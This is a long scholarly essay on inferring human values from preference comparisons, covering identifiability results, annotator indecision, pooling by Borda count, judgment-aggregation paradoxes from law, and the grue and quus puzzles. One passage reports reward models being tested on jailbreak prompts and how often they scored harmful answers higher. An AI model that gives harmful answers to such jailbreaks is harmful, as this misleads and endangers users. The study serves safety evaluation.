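Equal treatment favors neither option if someone asks only whether the first offender should be fined or jailed. A fine is better by one point if the court also fines the second offender, and worse by one point if it jails the second offender. For a person who weighs both possibilities equally, these cancel, and she will answer on other grounds, such as whether she thinks prison does any good. Flanigan and Si call a priority like equal treatment perfectly inseparable.

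Local comparisons provably cannot identify the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority. Adding such a priority to a person's values changes, at most, how noisy her answers look, and a learner can't distinguish that change from ordinary noise. The priority could have zero weight or account for almost everything she cares about. Neither unlimited data nor knowing in advance that she might hold such a priority would help.

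The resulting errors can be large. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a rule hands out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, each to either a person's relative or a stranger. Suppose the person puts 90 per cent of the weight on nobody going without and 10 per cent on helping family. Her concern that nobody goes without cancels out of every comparison, so the learner finds only the family concern, and the learned rule gives both goods to the relative. On Flanigan and Si's definitions, that rule scores 0.10 by her own values, while splitting the goods would score 0.95.

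An inseparable priority sometimes affects the answers in a way that misleads the learner. Suppose the person wants to split two goods as close as possible to 55:45 in favour of the first recipient. Giving one good to the first recipient avoids a 0:100 split if the other goes to the second, and she thinks 0:100 is slightly worse than 100:0. So when she averages over what might happen to the other good, she leans slightly towards the first recipient in every comparison. A learner that treats each case separately concludes that the first recipient should get everything.

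These results depend on Flanigan and Si's assumption that people who consider the rest of the rule when answering a local question treat all the possibilities for it alike. Someone with definite beliefs about the other cases would not, and judges often have such beliefs because they can read earlier decisions. If the question had said that the court fined the second offender last week, equal treatment would have favoured fining the first, and enough such questions could reveal how much weight she gives it. A series of judgments, each made with knowledge of the earlier ones, can contain evidence about equal treatment that isolated comparisons lack. An annotator who sees one prompt at a time, and doesn't know how the system answers similar ones, is much closer to the person in the theorem.

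A learned rule may still treat the two offenders alike if none of the person's other priorities depends on race, but the comparisons don't guarantee this. If anything else in the data leads the rule to treat the offenders differently, the learner has no evidence that she would object.

### When a person cannot decide

Even priorities that apply case by case can conflict. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or a thousand strangers. They add up the considerations on each side separately instead of keeping only the difference between the totals. If both totals are small, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, the person is indifferent. If both are large and nearly equal, she is conflicted. If she has to choose, her answer is recorded as a preference in either case.

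Some evidence suggests that people do feel this way. Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about who should receive a kidney, and one participant, torn between a patient with a dependent and another who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si later searched the 20 transcripts, each covering three comparisons, for signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 transcripts, and signs on two or more comparisons in eight. Hedging is common in speech, though, so the count probably includes some people who were only thinking aloud.

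A learner may be able to infer from a person's indecision considerations that a score conceals. In the earlier example of a dispute like *Riggs*, a score difference of 2.8 could mean 3 points for the maxim against 0.2 for the statute, or 10 against 7.2. Flanigan and Si's model can distinguish these accounts because it makes conflict depend on the difference as a share of the total, which is 88 per cent on the first account and 16 per cent on the second. If a person needs a difference of at least 25 per cent to make up her mind, a threshold Flanigan and Si use in one set of simulations, she would decide easily on the first account and report a conflict on the second, assuming the case matters enough for her not to be indifferent.

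Those simulations test what happens when undecided people have to answer anyway. Each simulated person had fixed weights for five features of the candidates, and the learner asked her to compare two candidates at a time, choosing the questions that looked most informative. The learner assumed that she always answered as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but she did so only when she had a clear preference. For when she had none, Flanigan and Si tried three other ways of answering, each with 40 sets of weights. The table gives the loss from the decisions the learner would then make, as a share of what was at stake.

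| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her weightiest priority that favours either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, the learner decided almost as well as if it had known the person's true weights, but its estimates of those weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. When undecided people chose by their top priority, the learner overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs. A developer who checked only typical decisions would see little wrong, because here too the learner predicted well without recovering the rationale.

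Flanigan and Si then let people say that they were undecided. In a setting with moderate indecision, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. For simulated people who always gave a definite answer, and whose noise fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions. It was 0.34 for a learner that discarded undecided answers. Undecided answers are informative because the learner can infer from them that the two sides nearly balance, or that neither matters much. Having people also say which of these was the case made almost no difference.

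The gains may be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, with some noise, but Flanigan and Si note that real people might choose the undecided option to avoid effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and randomly chosen ones might produce less informative reports. When indecision was most extreme, the idealised forced answers did better. Still, an undecided option is easy to add to an interface, and discarding undecided answers seems a poor way to handle them.

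Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about priorities that concern whole rules. A learner would first ask a person to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. It would then ask her to make comparisons and explain her answers, and it would reinterpret her earlier answers whenever a new priority emerged. A learner that knew she wanted a 55:45 split would not mistake her slight lean for a wish to give everything to one side.

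They have not yet tested this proposal on people, and it requires somebody to translate "treat people equally" into a formula that ranks rules. That step is awkward because there may be several reasonable formulas, and the person herself may be unsure which she meant. Knowing that a priority exists also doesn't reveal its weight. If the priority is perfectly inseparable, local comparisons still can't reveal the weight, so the learner would need to ask other questions, such as which of two complete policies she prefers.

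### Goals, mistakes and habits

So far the person has chosen according to her own values. But people misread questions, get tired, and are swayed by confident prose, and a learner that treats every choice as an expression of value will learn these failings too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask whether a learner could infer both a person's values and her failings from her behavior alone.

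They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function R measures how good each action is in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. Her complete behaviour π is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. To give the learner every advantage, they assume it already has a perfect description of π and only has to split it into p and R.

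It can't, because many pairs give the same π. Consider someone who always prefers the answer that refuses the killer his inheritance. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for giving him the farm | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the most reward | +1 | −1 | Refuses |
| Always picks the action with the least reward | −1 | +1 | Refuses |
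| Refuses out of fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Refuses |

On these three accounts, she wants the killer to lose, wants him to win but always acts against her wishes, or doesn't care. The same construction works for any behaviour. The action that maximises R is always the action that minimises −R, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves π unchanged. Every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

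A less artificial example of theirs is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

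The ambiguity does no harm when a learner only has to predict what a person will do, since all the pairs give the same predictions, but it matters when a system tries to serve her goals better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about the case where nothing limits the planner. For any course of action the system takes, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

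### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this approach does not solve the similar problem here. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A simplicity prior is a starting assumption that pairs with shorter programs are more likely to be right.

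Any planner and reward that together explain the behaviour, including the true pair, produce π when the planner is applied to the reward. A few more lines of code turn π into one of the odd pairs, such as a habit of doing π paired with no reward, so the odd pairs can never be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the true planner and the true reward takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is also about as short as the true one. Limiting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

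The second part of the argument is that the true pair is probably longer than the odd ones. A realistic account of a person has to specify how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of their values would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is extra information, which the behaviour doesn't contain. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by disagreement between and within cultures about what is rational, and by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method.

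This second part is open to doubt. Human values and biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, so their complexity doesn't show that the true pair is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. The shortest way to generate everything a person does may be to write down what she wants and how she thinks. The odd pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer than the true pair. The argument also seems to undermine ordinary science. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe by writing all of it into the initial conditions and adding a law that does nothing, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

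The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A shopper can be described as maximising her satisfaction or as minimising her dissatisfaction. Written as programs, the two descriptions are about equally long and differ only in their signs. Both predict what she will do, but neither shows which quantity an assistant ought to increase, because that depends on what would be good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case. That part of their argument would hold even if their conjecture about complexity were false.

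Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. One example is that people usually act in ways that promote what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. They see finding a minimal set of these assumptions as the natural next step and say that their result is "no reason for despair".

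### How much shared assumptions restore

Xing's model of limited attention, built for pairwise comparisons, makes it possible to see what each assumption contributes. In his model, the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses A over B is:

default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Here value means the annotator's judgment after fully considering both answers. Attention, which can't be negative, measures how much of the difference she notices. The default is any tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its fluency. Suppose she chooses A 73 per cent of the time, so that the logarithm of the odds is 1. Here are three explanations:

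| Explanation | Value of A − value of B | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is far better, but the difference is hard to notice | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better, but A is more fluent | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Xing proves that, without further restrictions, any values can fit any choice rates, given suitable defaults. He adds that a larger reward model, more comparisons or a Bayesian prior over rewards cannot by themselves resolve this ambiguity.

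But simple restrictions let us infer a lot from choices. If there are no defaults and attention can't be negative, then whenever annotators favour one answer, they must value it more. If attention is also the same for every pair, we can also infer the sizes of the differences from the choice rates, up to a common scale. The requirement that attention can't be negative is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it excludes people who reliably choose what they value less.

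The assumptions about defaults and attention are often false, and the data may contain no sign of this. Suppose an annotator has a steady liking for concise answers or familiar formats, beyond what she would endorse on reflection. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a liking perfectly if attention is constant. The fit would be excellent, but each score would be the sum of what she values and what merely appeals to her.

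Similar results hold for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer goals from sequences of actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an expert who chooses noisily but favours better actions, in an environment the learner fully understands. The expert's behaviour determines the reward except for a "potential", roughly an amount added on entering a situation and subtracted on leaving it. The potential doesn't affect which behaviour is best in that environment, so one fairly crude assumption about error removes nearly all the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

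That result assumes the learner knows what the person believes about the consequences of her actions. If the learner doesn't know this, different combinations of values and beliefs can explain the same choice. For example, a juror who votes to acquit may doubt the evidence or may think the law unjust. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't determine rewards, beliefs and patience together, and that economists and computer scientists have adopted different restrictions to get round this. Where the goal is obvious, as when a player serving in a match wants to win the game, researchers can use behaviour to study beliefs.

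The less an observer assumes about a person's competence, the less the observer can infer about her preferences from her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. It assumes only that she has no regret in the technical sense, meaning roughly that her average shortfall from the best available strategy approaches zero over time. In general, an observer can then infer which action she prefers in each situation but nothing about how she ranks the others. That would be a serious limitation in law, where a court may need to know which remedy is second best when the best is unavailable.

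Other researchers try to learn about error instead of assuming a fixed amount of it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how goals lead to behaviour from cases where the goals are known, and applying the result to cases where they aren't. This works only if somebody can say what the goals were in the known cases and people err in similar ways in the new ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets a learner put less trust in comparisons where cognitive bias seems likely. The learner then needs a way to recognise those comparisons, and any such method depends on a view about which influences on a choice count as bias.

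Experiments can help as well. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses between options that can succeed or fail, and who learns from the results as she perceives them. Suppose an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but she mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. She will think it succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can tell the two users apart from their actions alone, however long they watch.

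The result is more hopeful for confirmation bias, where a user discounts failures more heavily the more confident she already is. If an observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up and a biased one will probably stick with it. A finite run of failures is enough to distinguish the two with any desired reliability, provided the user is confident enough at the start. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect this bias without intervening.

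This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because their learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, including experiments. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user, who learn and choose in the same way apart from the bias. Within those limits, an experiment can reveal something that passive records, such as a finished preference dataset, can't.

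The impossibility result seems correct but less damaging than it first sounds, because a learner can reasonably assume that annotators don't want the opposite of what they choose. Distinguishing values from mistakes is a more practical difficulty, and reasonable people disagree about how to do it. Judge Earl faced this difficulty in *Riggs* when he refused to follow the North Carolina decision on the widow's dower. He could instead have treated that decision as evidence that the maxim against profiting from wrongdoing has limits. A learner could not determine from the two decisions alone which court had made the mistake.

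### Whether stated reasons escape the problem

Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies if a learner asks people what they want, because talking is also behaviour. If someone says that she wants the killer to lose, a planner that always works against her real wishes would explain both the statement and the choice. To treat her words as evidence of her values, the learner must assume that she is generally sincere and knows roughly what she wants.

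Those assumptions are modest, and people rely on them in nearly every conversation. A learner that accepts them can use what people say to learn things their choices leave undetermined. The dinner guest can explain that she left the apple to be polite. Someone designing a decision rule can say that equal treatment matters most to her, which no number of local comparisons would have revealed. An annotator can admit that she picked the longer answer because she was in a hurry.

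People also make mistakes about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, and other research in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A learner therefore needs to model errors in explanations as well as errors in choices. The two kinds of error have partly different causes. Haste may lead an annotator to choose a fluent but wrong answer, while a wish to look principled may lead her to give a better reason than her real one. Because the causes differ, agreement between her choices and her explanations gives a learner more reason to trust both than further choices made in the same haste would.

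## What is lost when many people's choices are pooled

Most preference datasets combine the choices of many people, so being able to infer one person's values from her choices and explanations would not be enough. The usual reward model has no information about who judged a response, so when annotators disagree, its score has to combine their views somehow.

### The voting rule inside the score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the annotator's instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices affected by hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, and a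 model that can give each response any score.

The Borda count is an old voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For responses to a prompt, the equivalent is:

BC(y) = the average, over the alternatives y′, of P(y preferred to y′)

In Xing's example, most annotators chose A over B, but the fitted scores put B above A because B had the higher Borda count.

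A Borda count depends on how many alternatives people rank below a response, not on how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are wealthy and lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points, because they may otherwise conclude that they can't afford college. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 3.2 points of value per user. But if all users choose the answer they value more, 80 per cent will choose the one that leaves the grant out, and its fitted score will be 1.39 higher.

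If the poorer students gained only 2 points, leaving the grant out would be better by 0.4 points on average, but the records would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always rank responses by their average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

Pooling gives the right ranking if, roughly, people's departures from the average value are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. This is plausible if annotators differ only through random error. It is false for the students, who differ enormously about the value of mentioning the grant.

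Ignoring intensity has some merit because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. However, the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who likes A best and B almost as much can help A by marking B as worse than some poor answer C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in real data, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In some of its comparisons annotators chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

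| Training data | Scores the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model often treated helpfulness as making up for harm, although no annotator had been asked to weigh one against the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, and judged responses by the bottom of the range. The better of two versions favoured the harmful answer in 13.4 per cent of cases, with 66.2 per cent agreement on helpfulness. The ranges were also wider for the pooled data than for either half, which suggests that the method can detect a conflict. But it doesn't identify the cause, which the researchers knew in this case because they knew how Anthropic had collected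 the comparisons.

### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose annotators compare two answers to whether a man who killed his uncle by careless driving should inherit from him, and they split 50–50. This could happen because each annotator is wavering and might answer differently tomorrow, because half firmly believe he should inherit and half firmly believe he shouldn't, or because nobody has a preference but the form required an answer.

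Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these explanations. In their model, an annotator may prefer the first answer (+1), prefer the second (−1), or have no preference (0). If she has none, she tosses a fair coin. Each annotator also has a stable type, which covers anything lasting that affects her answers. Three quantities then describe a comparison:

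- μ (mu) is the average preference across all annotators. The share who choose the first answer is (1 + μ)/2.
- τ (tau) is persistent disagreement. If each annotator could answer the same question many times, her answers would have an average, and τ is the variance of those averages from one type of annotator to another.
- α (alpha) is the proportion of responses in which the annotator has no preference.

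The three explanations share the same μ but would look different if the developer collected other data:

| Explanation | μ | τ | α | An annotator asked twice contradicts herself | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% of the time | Never |
| Two settled camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% of the time | Always |

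With enough anonymous forced choices, a learner can determine μ exactly, but it can infer only that α is at most 1 − |μ| and that τ is at most 1 − α − μ². Any values within those limits would produce the same records. The explanations call for different responses, however. A developer might reasonably average out the wavering, but offer each settled camp its own kind of answer. If nobody has a preference, it might be better to ask a different question. Saravanan and colleagues show that when two explanations fit the records equally well, any test based only on those records must be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

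Two changes to data collection would supply the missing information. First, researchers could ask some annotators the same question twice. Persistent disagreement, τ, is then twice the difference between the rate at which two different annotators disagree and the rate at which one annotator contradicts herself. If those rates are 50 per cent and 20 per cent, τ is 0.6. Second, researchers could let annotators abstain, and the share who do so is α. Both changes are needed to determine all three quantities, because repeated questions alone don't separate wavering from having no preference, and abstentions alone don't separate it from settled camps.

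These remedies rely on assumptions about annotators. An annotator who remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will make disagreement look more settled than it is. Waiting a few days and hiding the first choices, as in the study mentioned earlier, should reduce this risk. If annotators with no preference tend to pick the longer answer instead of choosing at random, then even μ partly measures that habit. A high τ also doesn't prove that people hold different values, because they may consistently differ in how they read the instructions or resolve conflicts between written principles. Abstentions are ambiguous too, since they can reflect a tie, a refusal or the inner conflict described in the previous section.

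Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. With 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 labels of each additional kind, only the combination of repeats and abstention reliably identified the right response to disagreement. This confirms that the formulas work when their assumptions hold, but the tests didn't measure how well real annotators fit those assumptions.

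### Linking choices to the people who made them

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses an answer more consistently the more she values it over the alternative, so the noise in her choices is evidence of how strongly she feels. Pooling her choices with other people's hides this evidence. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators value answer A 1 point more than answer B, and 30 per cent value B 5 points more than A. Together they will choose A about 51 per cent of the time, although B is better by 0.8 points on average. A population in which everyone slightly preferred A would produce the same choice rate.

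Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide a population into types, each with its own reward function. They prove that a learner that doesn't know who labelled what can't, in general, rank responses by their average reward across the population. This holds for any continuous curve relating reward differences to choices.

Without information about annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of people's reward differences, which a developer could otherwise use to make a rough correction. M-estimators, which include most practical learning methods, choose the values that minimise a loss averaged over the data. A consistent estimate would converge on the true variance as the data grew.

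The repair only requires knowing that two labels came from the same person, even if they concern different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict such pairs of choices, then use it to estimate how likely one person would be to give the same answer twice to a single question. Nobody has to answer twice, but the estimate depends on the model's accuracy. The corrected method is still an approximation. In a small simulation, it moved the trained system towards the responses with the highest average reward, whereas standard training had favoured a compromise between the types.

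Pooling can favour a compromise that few people strongly want. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one of three equal groups of readers strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones rank first in the pooled ranking because they win about 50.3 per cent of comparisons against each.

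The pooled ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then calculated Borda counts for different mixtures of alternatives. Changing the mixture could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These rewards come from a model of survey answers, so the figures are only suggestive evidence about choices between chatbot responses.

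The average reward isn't a neutral standard either. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The Bradley–Terry model also defines a unit of reward by how consistently someone chooses, so the average gives more weight to a decisive annotator than to a hesitant one who cares just as much.

### Courts without a single reason

Appeal judges usually sit in groups, and lawyers have found that a group's decision may have no reason that most of its members accept. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, discuss what they call the doctrinal paradox, which they first identified in the 1980s. Suppose the law makes a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges vote as follows:

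| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, and all three agree on the law. The defendant wins if they vote on the outcome, but loses if they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results. A learner given only the outcome might infer that there was no contract or that there was no breach, but a majority of the judges rejected each explanation.

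Majority voting isn't the only method with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider any procedure for turning individual judgments on connected propositions into collective ones. They require the collective judgments to be complete and consistent, and to include everything that follows from them. They prove that no procedure can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

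- It accepts every combination of rational individual views.
- It treats all individuals alike.
- It decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition, and uses the same rule for all of them.

A group can avoid incoherent judgments by giving up one of the conditions. Its members might discuss the case until their views converge, or they might give one person the final say. They might vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows, as a court does when it votes issue by issue. In the contract case, that would mean overriding the two judges who think the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit note that a group can also keep its judgments coherent by rejecting the majority's view on one of the premises.

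A hypothetical version of *Riggs* with three judges shows why this matters for transfer. The first votes for the daughters because nobody may profit from his own wrong. The second rejects that maxim but also votes for the daughters, because she thinks the legislature can't have meant murderers to inherit. The third applies the statute as written and votes for Elmer, so the daughters win two to one. The same judges then hear the murderer's claim on the insurance policy. The second and third think courts should enforce contracts as written, so he wins two to one. A learner that inferred the maxim from the first decision would predict the second one wrongly, even though no judge changed her mind.

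Kornhauser and Sager don't conclude that courts or legislatures should always vote on reasons. They imagine a community considering whether to ease restrictions on abortion. A third of its members oppose the change, a third support it for the sake of gender equality, and a third support it for the sake of personal autonomy. Two thirds therefore support the change, but neither reason has majority support. Kornhauser and Sager argue that the supporters may be more certain that the restrictions are unjust than about why, and that their shared verdict can itself justify the change. This seems a good defence of acting on the vote, but it doesn't help a learner predict how the community would decide a case that involved autonomy and not equality.

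They also think that the reasons matter less when a group pools preferences than when it pools judgments, which can be right or wrong by some external standard. Three friends choosing a restaurant can count votes, even if one cares about the distance and the others about the food. Preference datasets contain both preferences and judgments, and the reward model pools them the same way.

### How much pooling costs

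Pooling loses less when a dispute is lopsided, as many are. If 90 per cent of annotators choose the same answer, μ is 0.8, so τ can be at most 0.36 and α at most 0.2. But these limits reflect only how common disagreement is, and the losing side may still have a lot at stake, like the students who needed the grant. Developers also can't easily tell which comparisons are lopsided when they have only a few labels for each.

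The legal paradox may be uncommon too. Kornhauser and Sager say that in most cases the method of voting makes no difference. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives a condition that rules the paradox out. The condition holds if the judges can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority's views are then exactly those of the judge in the middle, so they are coherent if hers are. The three judges in the contract case can't be lined up this way, because each is alone on one of the questions and would have to stand at one of the two ends. Even where the condition holds, a different judge may be in the middle in the next case, so a series of decisions needn't follow one person's principles.

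Pooling may also be good enough for training a useful system. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained reward models on their choices. A model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6 per cent of test cases, compared with 93.9 per cent for a model trained with labels from every type. The loss is modest, but the types differed only in their taste for length, and no small minority had far more at stake than everyone else. Shirali and colleagues regard the trained system as a tool for making decisions and don't think it represents the population's collective values.

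The best reply is that developers can afford to collect better data. Recording an anonymous identifier for each annotator and adding an abstain button would cost almost nothing, but measuring disagreement on every question would be expensive. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence of classifying one question correctly, when τ and α are each at least 0.1 away from the chosen thresholds. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 labels with abstention allowed. Such guarantees are conservative, but real datasets have only a handful of labels per comparison. Estimating the average τ for a whole dataset would be much cheaper. A few thousand questions, each with one repeat and one second opinion, would give a fairly precise figure, though it wouldn't show which questions divide people into camps.

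Better data can show what each person thinks, but the developer still has to decide how to combine their views. In the contract case, we know every judge's opinion on every issue, but the defendant's liability still depends on how the court counts the votes. Kornhauser and Sager recommend that judges in such a case also vote on which method to use. Annotators who compare responses don't normally vote on the method, so the developer chooses it for them, often simply by using the standard loss.

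## Getting from a finite set of decisions to a general principle

Suppose a single court has decided 500 cases consistently and without error, so that careless annotators and divided voters are not a problem, and a learner has a complete record of the facts and results. The learner still has to infer a principle that covers the next case, and many incompatible principles fit the record. Yet children learn rules from a few examples and law students learn principles from casebooks, so the inference must often succeed, and its success depends on what the learner assumes beforehand.

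### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose we choose a future date and call a thing "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since that depends on which words we start with. If "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", were basic, the definition of "green" would have to mention the date. His own solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in successful predictions. This solution relies on people's habits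 of prediction rather than on the emeralds themselves.

Saul Kripke found a more radical doubt in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, and set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers all fit this suggestion. She can't refute it by quoting the instructions she learned, because the sceptic can reinterpret them too. Her dispositions don't settle it either, since they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. Goodman's puzzle is about what an observer can infer, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that any fact about the person adding makes 125 the answer she ought to give. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts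 that no such fact exists, and says that we take someone to mean addition by "plus" when her answers agree with the community's. This test gives little help in a hard case, where the community disagrees.

### Counting the rules that fit

Even in a simple setting, the number of possible rules is very large. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every case completely, such as whether the heir killed deliberately and whether there was a valid will. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns of facts. A rule gives one of two verdicts for each pattern, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

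Each newly decided pattern halves the number of rules that fit. If the court's 500 decisions all concern different patterns, 524 patterns remain undecided, and 2^524 rules (about 5 followed by 157 zeros) agree with all 500 decisions. For any undecided pattern, exactly half of these rules favour each side. A learner that treated every rule as equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about the next new pattern, and this would still be true after 1,023 decisions, with one pattern left.

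Most of the rules that fit the decisions are absurd, and any sensible learner would ignore them. The learner's prior, rather than the decisions, provides the grounds for ignoring them, as entrenchment does for Goodman.

The count also starts from a given list of ten facts, whereas in law somebody has to decide which facts to record. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander points out in *Bad Beginnings* (1996) that a later court knows an earlier case only through the published opinion. The judge who wrote it chose which details to include, and her reasons for the decision guided that choice.

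### What a single case decides

Lawyers have long disagreed about how to find a decision's *ratio decidendi*, the ground that binds later courts. A famous example is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that if her account was true, the manufacturer had owed her a duty to take care.

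Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that we can find a case's *ratio* by combining the decision with the facts the judge treated as material. Julius Stone objected in 1959 that each fact can be described at several levels of generality. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the snail was also a noxious foreign body and a hidden defect, the bottle was also a container and an article for sale, and the defendant was a maker of soft drinks, a manufacturer, and a person whose work could injure others. If a case has five such facts with four levels each, there are 4^5 = 1,024 ways to state what it decided. The narrowest covers little more than snails in ginger beer, and the widest covers nearly all careless injuries.

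Later decisions narrow the choice. In 1935 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, applied *Donoghue* to woollen underwear containing a chemical that had given the wearer dermatitis. Lawyers could then rule out the versions of the principle limited to food and drink, but they could not tell from the case whether the duty extended to careless advice.

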